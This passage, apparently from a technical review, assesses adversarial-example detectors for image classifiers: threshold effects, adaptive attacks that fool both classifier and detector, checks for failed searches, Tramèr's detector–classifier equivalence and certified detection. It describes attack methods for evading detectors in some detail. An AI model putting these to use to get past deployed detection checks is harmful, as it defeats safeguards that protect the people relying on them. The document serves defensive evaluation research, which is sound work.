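Those numbers are invented, but the published results show the same pattern. At a 50% false positive rate, the system withstood the attack on 74.8%, 73.0% and 68.5% of images for $\lambda$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 respectively. The attack was strongest at the largest value tried, which suggests that a larger one might have been stronger still. At a 5% false positive rate the order was the same (23.4%, 22.6% and 20.7%), but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

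### Thresholds, and what AUC leaves out

A deployed detector uses one threshold, while AUC averages performance over all thresholds. Suppose 40% of attacked images score higher than every natural image and the other 60% have the same score distribution as natural images. The AUC is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, which suggests a moderately useful detector. But at a 5% false positive rate, the detector misses $0.6 \times 0.95 = 57\%$ of the attacked images.

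*Learning to Verify* reports almost this situation. Its detector is a second classifier, the verifier, which flags an image if it gives too little probability to the first classifier's label. Under an attack on both models on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 79%, yet 57% of the images that fooled the classifier also passed the verifier. Under an attack with an $\ell_2$ budget, the AUC was 65% and 96% of such images passed.

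*GraphRectify* also uses AUC as its main measure, with an average of 0.877 over all its tests. At a fixed threshold, the detector correctly labeled 70.8% of inputs as natural or attacked. The classifier was right on 9.0% of attacked images. These figures don't determine how often an attack beats both models, because that depends on whether the detector catches the same images that fool the classifier. *A Few Large Shifts* shows that if the classifier is right on a share $a$ of attacked images and the detector flags a share $d$, the system withstands the attack on at least $\max(a, d)$ and at most $\min(1, a+d)$ of them. With $a = 0.09$ and, for example, $d = 0.70$, attackers would succeed on 21% to 30% of images. Reporting how often attacks beat both models would remove this uncertainty.

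A threshold set for 5% false positives can also produce a different rate in practice. When the same paper set thresholds from samples of only 100 natural images, the false positive rate averaged 5.25% but exceeded 8% for some samples. A threshold set on clean photographs flagged 35% of harmless images with added noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Setting a new threshold for each kind of image brought the rates back to about 5%, but the defender has to know what kind of images to expect.

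### Why AutoAttack does not test a detector

The standard AutoAttack package contains four attacks: two versions of PGD, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search. All four use only the classifier's output and succeed when the label is wrong. Nothing in them keeps a detector's score low, so running AutoAttack against a system with a detector amounts to a zero-knowledge attack. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* caught 88.9% of AutoAttack's images at a 5% false positive rate. When the attack took the detector into account, the system withstood it on as few as 20.7% of images.

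Treating "adversarial" as an extra class of the classifier, as Carlini and Wagner did, would make the detector part of the model that AutoAttack attacks. But an untargeted attack counts any label other than the true one as a success, so AutoAttack would report images flagged as "adversarial" as successful attacks. The tester would have to run a targeted attack towards each of the real wrong classes instead.

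*Learning to Verify* uses AutoAttack only to produce starting points, then runs 80 more PGD steps that take the verifier into account. On CIFAR-10, 57.1% of successful attacks passed the verifier, almost the same as the 57.2% with PGD alone.

Tramèr and colleagues doubted in 2020 that any package could do this job. They wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. They reported that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but that the tests were still inadequate. A common mistake was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

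It is still easy to overestimate robustness by relying on an existing attack. *A Few Large Shifts* ran the orthogonal attack with its published protocol, and the system held up on 33.7% of images at a 5% false positive rate. A weighted attack that the researchers wrote for their own detector lowered this to between 20.7% and 23.4%. Relying on the orthogonal attack would therefore have overestimated the system's robustness by at least ten points, even though that attack was designed for detectors.

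The 2020 argument is strongest against a fixed script. The work it describes is reading a paper and its code, guessing where the defence might fail, writing a loss and revising it after each failure. The argument does not show that a program able to do those things would also fail.

### How recent papers test the joint problem

Five detector papers from 2025 and 2026 include tests against attackers who know about the detector, but the attacks and measures differ too much to rank the results.

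| Paper | Attacks that use the detector | Main result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| *A Few Large Shifts* | Weighted loss with three values of $\lambda$; orthogonal descent | System holds up on 20.7% to 33.7% of images at 5% false positives |
| *GeoDetect* | Weighted loss with one weight; selective descent | Nearest-neighbour AUC falls from 99.99% to 67.8% on one model and from 99.75% to 51.4% on another |
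| *Learning to Verify* | Joint attacks with four optimisers | 57% of successful attacks pass on CIFAR-10, or 96% under an $\ell_2$ budget |
| *GraphRectify* | Weighted loss with both weights at 1; four optimisers | Average AUC of 0.877 |
| *USAD* | Classifier loss combined with the detector's statistic | Flags 81.8% of batches of ten |

*GraphRectify* and *USAD* use only a weighted loss. *Learning to Verify* trains its verifier on images from a weighted loss, then tests it with what it describes as direct joint attacks. It varies the optimiser but doesn't name an attack that alternates between the two goals. PGD, PGD with adaptive step sizes and refined AutoAttack images all gave results between 57.1% and 57.5% on CIFAR-10. Such close agreement suggests that the optimisers had reached about the limit of that approach, but a different approach might still do better.

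The best evidence in that paper is a comparison with simpler detectors, each tested against an attack on its own score. On CIFAR-10, 98% to 100% of successful attacks passed these detectors. In one test, removing the adaptive training from the verifier raised the share that passed from 54% to nearly 100%. The training clearly helps, though more than half of the attacks still get through.

*A Few Large Shifts* is unusual in measuring how much fooling the classifier conflicts with lowering the detector's score. On natural images, the gradients for fooling the classifier and for lowering the recovery score were nearly unrelated, with a median cosine of −0.03. After a successful PGD attack on the classifier, the median was −0.76, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of images. The logit score showed no such conflict, with a median of 0.09. At a cosine of −0.76, a single step makes progress on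 both goals only if $\lambda$ is within about 30% of the ratio of the gradients' lengths, and an orthogonal step lowers the classifier loss by only about 42% as much as a plain one. This may help explain why the orthogonal attack did worse here. However, the researchers measured the angles on images from an attack that ignored the detector, and an adaptive attack might pass through regions with less conflict.

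*GeoDetect* describes its detector as robust to both of its adaptive attacks. This description is not very informative, because the paper also calls the weighted-attack results robust, and some of those are close to chance. Another version of the detector, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, kept an AUC of 83.8% on one model but fell to 31.6% on another.

*USAD* tests images in batches, so an attacker can hide a few attacked images among natural ones. With batches of 50 and ordinary PGD, the combined test flagged every batch that contained only attacked images, but only 35% of batches in which four out of five images were natural. The spread statistic alone still flagged 78% of those, so combining the statistics, which helped against the adaptive attack, made diluted batches harder to detect. An attack must both evade the detector and fool the classifier, but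 the adaptive results give only the share of batches flagged, not the share of images that still fooled the classifier.

### Telling a failed search from a robust detector

When an attack fails, a tester can look for the cause by running it on problems known to have a solution. The simplest is to attack the detector alone. The tester starts from an adversarial image that the detector flags, ignores the label, and tries to lower the detector's score while staying within the budget. The original natural image is within the budget, so if it passes the detector, as it usually does, a solution exists. If the attack still can't find an unflagged image, the likely cause is a missing or misleading gradient. On the two-pixel image, this test would reveal the zero gradient at the centre of the disc.

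Attacking the classifier alone tests the other requirement. This attack should succeed on almost every image if the classifier has no defence of its own. If both separate attacks succeed but the joint attack fails, the remaining explanations are that the goals conflict, that the combined loss is poor, or that no input meets both requirements.

Another way to check an attack is to run it with a budget so large that a successful adversarial example must exist. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1, the attacker may turn the image into any other image, including a natural picture of the target class that the detector passes. An attack that still fails has missed an example that exists, which is a reason to distrust its failures at smaller budgets too. *A Few Large Shifts* tested the orthogonal attack at two budgets, and the system withstood it on 75.4% of images at 0.01 and 33.7% at 8/255. Robustness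 should fall as the budget grows, as it did here, but the adaptive tests stopped at 8/255, so they don't show whether the attack would have succeeded on every image at a larger budget.

Budgets in different norms allow a similar check. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 limits the $\ell_2$ length of a perturbation to 1.74. The $\ell_2$ budget of 3 in *Learning to Verify* therefore allows every image the $\ell_\infty$ attacks could reach, so a perfect search under the $\ell_2$ budget should do at least as well as one under the $\ell_\infty$ budget. The $\ell_2$ attack passed this check, since 96% of its successful attacks got past the verifier, compared with 57% for the $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

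More steps should also make an attack stronger, or at least no weaker, but in *GraphRectify* the attacks got weaker as steps were added. The detector's AUC was 0.836 against the one-step attack, 0.874 against the 20-step attack and 0.912 against the 100-step attack. The longer attacks may have kept making the classifier more confident in the wrong label even though this raised the detector score, or they may have got stuck. Either way, the higher AUCs are weak evidence of robustness. Trying weights other than 1 would help to decide between these explanations.

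Restarts matter for the same reason. With $\lambda = 1$ and a 5% false positive rate, the average of 20.7% in *A Few Large Shifts* had a standard deviation of 8 points over five runs. An attacker needs only one success per image, so the relevant figure is the share of images that survived all five runs. That share can't be higher than the share that survived the attacker's best single run, and it would probably be lower. An evaluator should count an image as broken if any attempt succeeded, across all restarts, values of $\lambda$ and kinds of attack, rather than average the attempts or report only the strongest one.

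An attacker who knows about the detector should also do no worse than one who doesn't, since they can always use the simpler attack. Some results in *GeoDetect* fail this check. When the attack targeted the joint representation of picture and text in the ALBEF model, the neighbour-growth detector's AUC rose from 74.3% under the plain attack to 89.8% under the adaptive one. The adaptive test also used smaller reference batches, which may account for part of the rise, but 89.8% still isn't a reliable measure of the detector's robustness.

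Finally, a gradient-free attack can reveal whether a detector only hides its gradient, provided that the attack uses the detector's output. *A Few Large Shifts* ran a gradient-free attack with 1,000 queries per image. It reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, but the system with the detector withstood it on 97.6% of images. The attack queried only the classifier, so it could not search for images that the detector would pass. The much lower figures from the gradient attacks already show that the detector is weaker than this result suggests. A more useful test would query both models and keep only changes that bring the image closer to satisfying both requirements.

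## Whether detection adds robustness

When an attack fails, the detector may have removed the joint solutions or only made them harder to find. An evaluator can tell which by comparing the distance from a natural image to its nearest joint solution with the distance to the nearest misclassified image. If the detector adds robustness, the nearest joint solution is clearly farther away than the nearest misclassified image.

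By this measure, the disc-shaped detector in the two-pixel example adds very little robustness. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the nearest misclassified point is $(0.6, 0.8)$, at distance 0.447. It already lies outside the disc, so the detector adds nothing. Under $\ell_\infty$, the nearest misclassified point is $(0.667, 0.667)$, at distance 0.333, and the detector flags it. The nearest joint solution is about $(0.611, 0.779)$, at distance 0.389, so the detector adds 17%. Yet signed steps with exact projection never found a joint solution, even with a budget of 0.5.

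### The extra distance that early detectors required

Carlini and Wagner measured this distance for real detectors in 2017. Their attacks search for the smallest successful change, so a detector that removes nearby joint solutions should make that change larger. The table gives average $\ell_2$ distances for targeted attacks. The last column gives the size of the change, in colour levels out of 255, if it were spread evenly over all the pixel values of an image.

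| Images | Detector | Distance without it | Distance with it | Levels per value, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse's extra class | 2.05 | 2.26 | 21 |
| MNIST | Gong's separate network | 2.05 | 2.31 | 21 |
| MNIST | Feinman's activation test | 2.05 | 3.81 | 35 |
| MNIST | Feinman's dropout test | 2.05 | 3.68 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10 | Metzen's detector | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Feinman's dropout test | about a fifth of 1.1 | 1.1 | 5 |

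On MNIST, the first two detectors raised the distance by only 10% to 13%. Feinman's two tests raised it by 80% or more, and Carlini and Wagner judged that people could begin to notice the changes at a distance of 3.81 and nearly could at 3.68. On CIFAR-10, they found none of the changes visible. Metzen's detector raised the distance by 34%, but the average change rose only from 0.8 to 1 level per value. Even with the fivefold increase for dropout, the altered images looked like the originals.

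These distances can overstate what a detector adds. An attack finds an input that fools both the classifier and the detector, but not necessarily the nearest one, so a better attack might need a smaller change. The baseline also matters. One of the ten defences gave the classifier only 25 combinations of pixels instead of the full MNIST image. This made the network nearly three times as hard to attack as it was with full images, but still easier to attack than almost any ordinary convolutional network without a defence.

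Dropout is the strongest evidence that a detector can rule out nearby images that fool both the classifier and the detector. An attacker who doesn't know which neurons the detector will switch off needs an image that works for nearly every choice. Carlini and Wagner compare this to finding an image that fools a network the attacker has never seen, which requires about four times the usual distortion on CIFAR-10. They considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

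### A robust detector gives a robust classifier

Tramèr approaches the question from the other side, by asking what would follow if a detector really were robust. Let $F$ be the classifier and detector treated as one system, which returns either a label or a rejection. From $F$, Tramèr builds a classifier $h$ that never rejects. Given an image $z$, it works as follows:

1. If $F$ labels $z$, return that label.
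2. If $F$ rejects $z$, search for any image $w$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ that $F$ does not reject, and return the label of $w$.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

The claim is that if $F$ is robust on a natural image $x$ at $\varepsilon$ (it labels $x$ correctly and mislabels nothing within $\varepsilon$), then $h$ gives the correct label to every $z$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$.

Suppose first that $F$ labels $z$. Since $z$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, the label can't be wrong. Now suppose that $F$ rejects $z$. The search in step 2 must succeed, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ and $F$ labels $x$. The search may return some other image $w$, but the triangle inequality limits how far $w$ can be from $x$:

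$$d(x,w) \;\le\; d(x,z) + d(z,w) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \;=\; \varepsilon.$$

So $F$ cannot give $w$ a wrong label either, and $h$ returns the correct label. This holds for each natural image separately, so $h$ is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ on at least as large a share of images as $F$ is at $\varepsilon$.

An example on a number line shows why the budget halves. The natural image is at 0. $F$ gives the correct label up to a distance of 1, rejects from 1 to 3, and gives a wrong label from 3 onwards, so it is robust at a budget of 2.8. $h$ searches within half that budget, 1.4, of the image it receives. If the attacked image is at 1.4, the search covers 0 to 2.8, where every image that $F$ accepts has the correct label. If the attacked image is at 2, the search covers 0.6 to 3.4 and may return a wrong label.

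The classifier $h$ is slow because step 2 has to search a non-convex set for an unflagged image. This search is closely related to the projection that stops ordinary PGD from handling a detector. Tramèr therefore does not propose $h$ as a practical defence. The construction is useful because it needs no extra training data and turns any claim about a detector into a claim about a classifier.

### A robust classifier gives a robust detector

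The construction also works in reverse. Suppose a classifier $f$ is robust on $x$ at $\varepsilon/2$. We can build a system that accepts $z$ if $f$ gives the same label to every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$, and rejects $z$ otherwise. This system is robust on $x$ at $\varepsilon$.

To see why, suppose the system gives a wrong label to some $z$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Then $f$ gives that wrong label to everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$, including the midpoint between $x$ and $z$. But the midpoint is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, where $f$ is always correct, so no such $z$ exists.

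Tramèr states both results for any measure of distance, but the reverse result also requires a midpoint between the two images. A midpoint always exists under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, but may not under $\ell_0$, which counts changed values. If $z$ differs from $x$ in three values, no image differs from both in only one value, so a classifier that withstands one change does not give a detector that withstands three.

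Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because the result, such as 011, is not a valid message. Choosing the nearer valid message corrects only one flipped bit, half as many. In Tramèr's analogy, natural images are the valid messages, the attacker's change is the noise, and $h$ decodes by looking for a valid message nearby.

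Detection can add some robustness, but the gain may be small. Tramèr found that the best classifier of 2021 trained without extra data correctly classified 85% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and 79% at 4/255. The reverse construction turns this classifier into a slow detector that works at 4/255, where adding a reject option raises robust accuracy from 79% to 85%. However, the system performs worse on natural images because it also rejects those that lie too close to a decision boundary.

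### Where the equivalence stops

The argument does not apply to some attacks because their size does not satisfy the triangle inequality. An adversarial patch, for example, lets the attacker replace a small region of the image, such as a 5 × 5 pixel square. Placing a patch in one corner of $x$ gives $z$, and placing another in the opposite corner of $z$ gives $w$, but no single patch turns $x$ into $w$. A system that withstands any single patch may therefore still mislabel $w$.

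The construction also needs labels. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), which studies how attackers copy models, applies it to detecting unusual inputs. Someone who can recognise unusual images but has no labels for the ordinary ones cannot build a classifier from that ability alone.

$h$ relies on a fixed response to each image, so it does not apply to a system that sees many inputs before it answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives an efficient algorithm that labels test examples in batches and may abstain on some of them. It keeps both errors and abstentions low even when the test examples are arbitrary. Allowing a system to reject inputs can therefore help considerably when it can compare them with each other.

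Many limits on classifiers do carry over to detectors. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that on certain tasks, any classifier with high accuracy on natural inputs must have low accuracy under attack. The same then holds for a system with a detector, at twice the budget. (Tramèr's paper prints half the budget at this point, but the theorem supports only twice.)

### Checking what published detectors claimed

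Tramèr used the construction to check 14 published detectors. Few of the papers reported robust accuracy as he defines it, so he often computed a lower bound from their other figures:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{miss rate} - \text{natural error}.$$

For example, one CIFAR-10 detector wrongly flagged 20% of natural images and missed 19% of attacks within an $\ell_2$ budget of 4, and its classifier mislabelled 5% of natural images. These error rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier of 2021 reached 10% at a budget of 2.

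The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a slow classifier that was more robust than the best one known. The table shows eight of these detectors, named after their designers.

| Detector | Images | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
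| Li | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu | ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Jha | ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Some of the gaps are very large, but a few, such as Yu's, are too small to mean much. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of them tested their detectors only against attacks that weren't designed to evade detection.

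The check can give reason to doubt a detector, but passing it doesn't show that the detector is robust. The noise test of Roth and colleagues passes because its claimed robustness was lower than the best classifier's, yet logit matching later evaded the test completely.

Classifiers have improved since 2021. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The best CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 75.28% of attacked images at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and the best ImageNet model correctly classifies 62.12% at 4/255.

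These figures are enough to recheck three of the claims, because a classifier can't do better at a larger budget than at a smaller one. No listed model can exceed 75.28% at 10/255 or 13/255, but the claims for Lee's and Li's detectors imply 81% and 80% at those budgets. The claim for Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implies 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, where no listed model can exceed 62.12%. The leaderboard does not settle Miller's claim of 75% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.45, because its $\ell_2$ results are for a budget of 0.5, where the best model reaches 87.28%.

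### Could slow computation buy robustness?

A defender of these detectors can reply that they imply only a slow classifier. If unlimited computing time makes robust classification much easier, it isn't surprising that a slow classifier would beat the leaderboard, and the claims made for the detectors may be true.

Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether computing time helps in this way, but he doubts it. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that for one artificial task, greater robustness requires more training data no matter how much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on its own training images, so the difficulty is making that robustness carry over to new images. The classifier $h$ also makes very limited use of its extra time, since it only searches around each input with an already trained detector.

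Other researchers have constructed tasks in which robust classification requires enormous computation. Tramèr considers these tasks unnatural and points out that human vision already solves the natural version quickly. This is reasonable, but it shows only that a fast robust classifier can exist, not that current methods could find one as easily as a slow one.

The leaderboard also provides little evidence about slow classifiers, because RobustBench discourages defences that run an optimisation loop on each input. Such loops often obstruct gradient-based attacks without adding much robustness. Since $h$ runs one, Tramèr's check compares an implied slow classifier with the best fast ones. Failing the check therefore does not refute a detector, but it is a good reason to test the detector with a much stronger attack.

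### Certified detectors

A certificate proves that no permitted change can succeed, so it avoids the uncertainty about attacks. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$.

| Detector's budget | Certified robust accuracy with detection | Certified robust accuracy of the classifier at half the budget |
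|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures match the prediction to within two points. At a budget of 8/255, the detector has a certified accuracy of 37%, four points higher than the classifier's 33%.

Two close matches are encouraging but not strong evidence. Tramèr notes that his argument is less meaningful for certified defences, since more computing time clearly helps there. Given enough time, a defender could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the perturbation budget.

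Another way to certify a detector is to use the classifier's margin, which is its top logit minus the second-highest. Suppose a change of length 1 in the image can alter the difference between any two logits by at most $L$. If an attack of length at most $\varepsilon$ changes the label, the new label's logit was no higher than the old label's before the attack, so it can be at most $L\varepsilon$ higher afterwards. A detector that flags every image with a margin of $L\varepsilon$ or less therefore catches every successful attack. With $L = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it flags every image with a margin of 5 or less, including natural ones.

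The guarantee depends on $L$ being large enough, and a larger $L$ means more false positives. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) studies detectors based on this kind of bound. It finds that training the classifier on PGD attacks or noisy images also improves detection, because natural images then have larger margins. As in Tramèr's result, the detector becomes more robust when the classifier does.

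### Training detectors on joint attacks

Training a detector on images that already fool both the classifier and the detector might block some attacks that would get past an ordinary detector. Metzen and colleagues had some success with this in 2017, but only against the kind of weighted attack they had used in training. Retraining barely helped Hosseini and colleagues. The version of Metzen's detector that Carlini and Wagner defeated was trained only on standard attacks, so their result doesn't show how the retrained version would have done.

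Lapid and colleagues reported much better results in 2024 with a method called RADAR. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate network as the detector, first on ordinary PGD attacks, then for 20 more passes through the data on batches that are half natural images and half images from orthogonal descent against both models. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is 16/255, twice the usual one, and each attack takes 100 steps.

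Before the second stage, the six detectors tested on CIFAR-10 had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD, but orthogonal descent succeeded on 84% of images on average at a 5% false positive rate. After the second stage, orthogonal descent succeeded on about 1% of images and selective descent on about 2%. Results on street-view house numbers and on 50 ImageNet classes were similar. The detectors also worked when the attack used a different classifier from the one they were trained with.

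RADAR trains on orthogonal descent and is then tested against the same attack or a similar one, so the detector may have learned to recognise the images these attacks produce rather than adversarial images in general.

The attacks generally succeeded less often as their budget grew. At some smaller budgets, orthogonal descent succeeded on up to 17% of images, but at 16/255 it succeeded on at most 5% for any of the CIFAR-10 detectors. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the attacks at 16/255 must have missed images that fool both the classifier and the detector. A possible reason is that they push images towards the edge of the budget, where the detector was trained on many examples. The step size of 0.03 is nearly half the budget, which would make it hard to settle away from the edge.

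Lapid and colleagues also found that after the second stage, the attacker's loss soon stopped falling and stayed far higher than before, which they interpret as robustness. A stuck search would produce the same pattern. Attacks with smaller steps, random restarts and a weighted loss would help distinguish the two explanations.

Tramèr's check gives another reason for doubt. The VGG-13 classifier is right on 94.2% of natural CIFAR-10 images, its detector wrongly flags 5%, and almost no attacks succeed. From these figures, the bound gives a robust accuracy of about 89% at 16/255. That implies there is a slow classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the best model on RobustBench reaches 75.28%. Either RADAR contains a large advance in robust classification, or stronger attacks would find many more inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector.

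The verifier in *Learning to Verify* (2026), a later detector trained on joint attacks, had more modest results. On CIFAR-10, it missed over half of the attacks that fooled the classifier.

### Detectors under adaptive attack in 2026

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) includes a review of defences, which says that adaptive attacks quickly break proposed defences or that the defences cover only a narrow set of attacks. Published results for detectors mostly fit this description, though some detectors have withstood the attacks that their designers or others tried.

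The detector ContraNet generates a new image from the classifier's label and compares it with the input. In a comparison by Lapid and colleagues, it withstood both orthogonal and selective descent on about 90% of images, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. Tramèr's check would have flagged this result in 2021, when the best classifier without extra data reached 79% robust accuracy at 4/255. The check is inconclusive now, because the robust accuracy of the best model on RobustBench could be anywhere between 75% and 94% at 4/255.

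Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, propose a detector that follows how an image's internal features move from layer to layer. They report that adaptive attacks lower its detection rate only to 85%. But neither attacker had full access to the detector. One saw only whether it had flagged an image, and the other knew which features it used. An attacker with perfect knowledge could therefore lower the rate further.

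A defender can also add a detector to a classifier that is already robust. In *A Few Large Shifts*, adding a detector to a classifier that was right on 55.9% of attacked images produced a system that withstood 83.1%. With a much weaker classifier, the figure rose from 6.8% to 77.4%. The system with the stronger classifier would have withstood 88.1% if the detector and classifier had failed independently, so the two tended to fail on the same images. These gains depend on the strength of the attack and do not count the natural images that the detector rejects.

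Rejecting 5% of natural images lowers a system's accuracy by about as much as robust training does. Lapid and colleagues argue that training only the detector avoids the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy because the classifier doesn't change, but this leaves out the natural images the detector rejects. Bunzel finds that the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 93.6% of natural images, about six points below the best ordinary classifier. It is right on 75% of attacked images at a perturbation budget of 8/255. At the same budget and a 5% false positive rate, a system combining an ordinary classifier with the detector from *A Few Large Shifts* withstood the strongest attack on that detector for only 21% of images.
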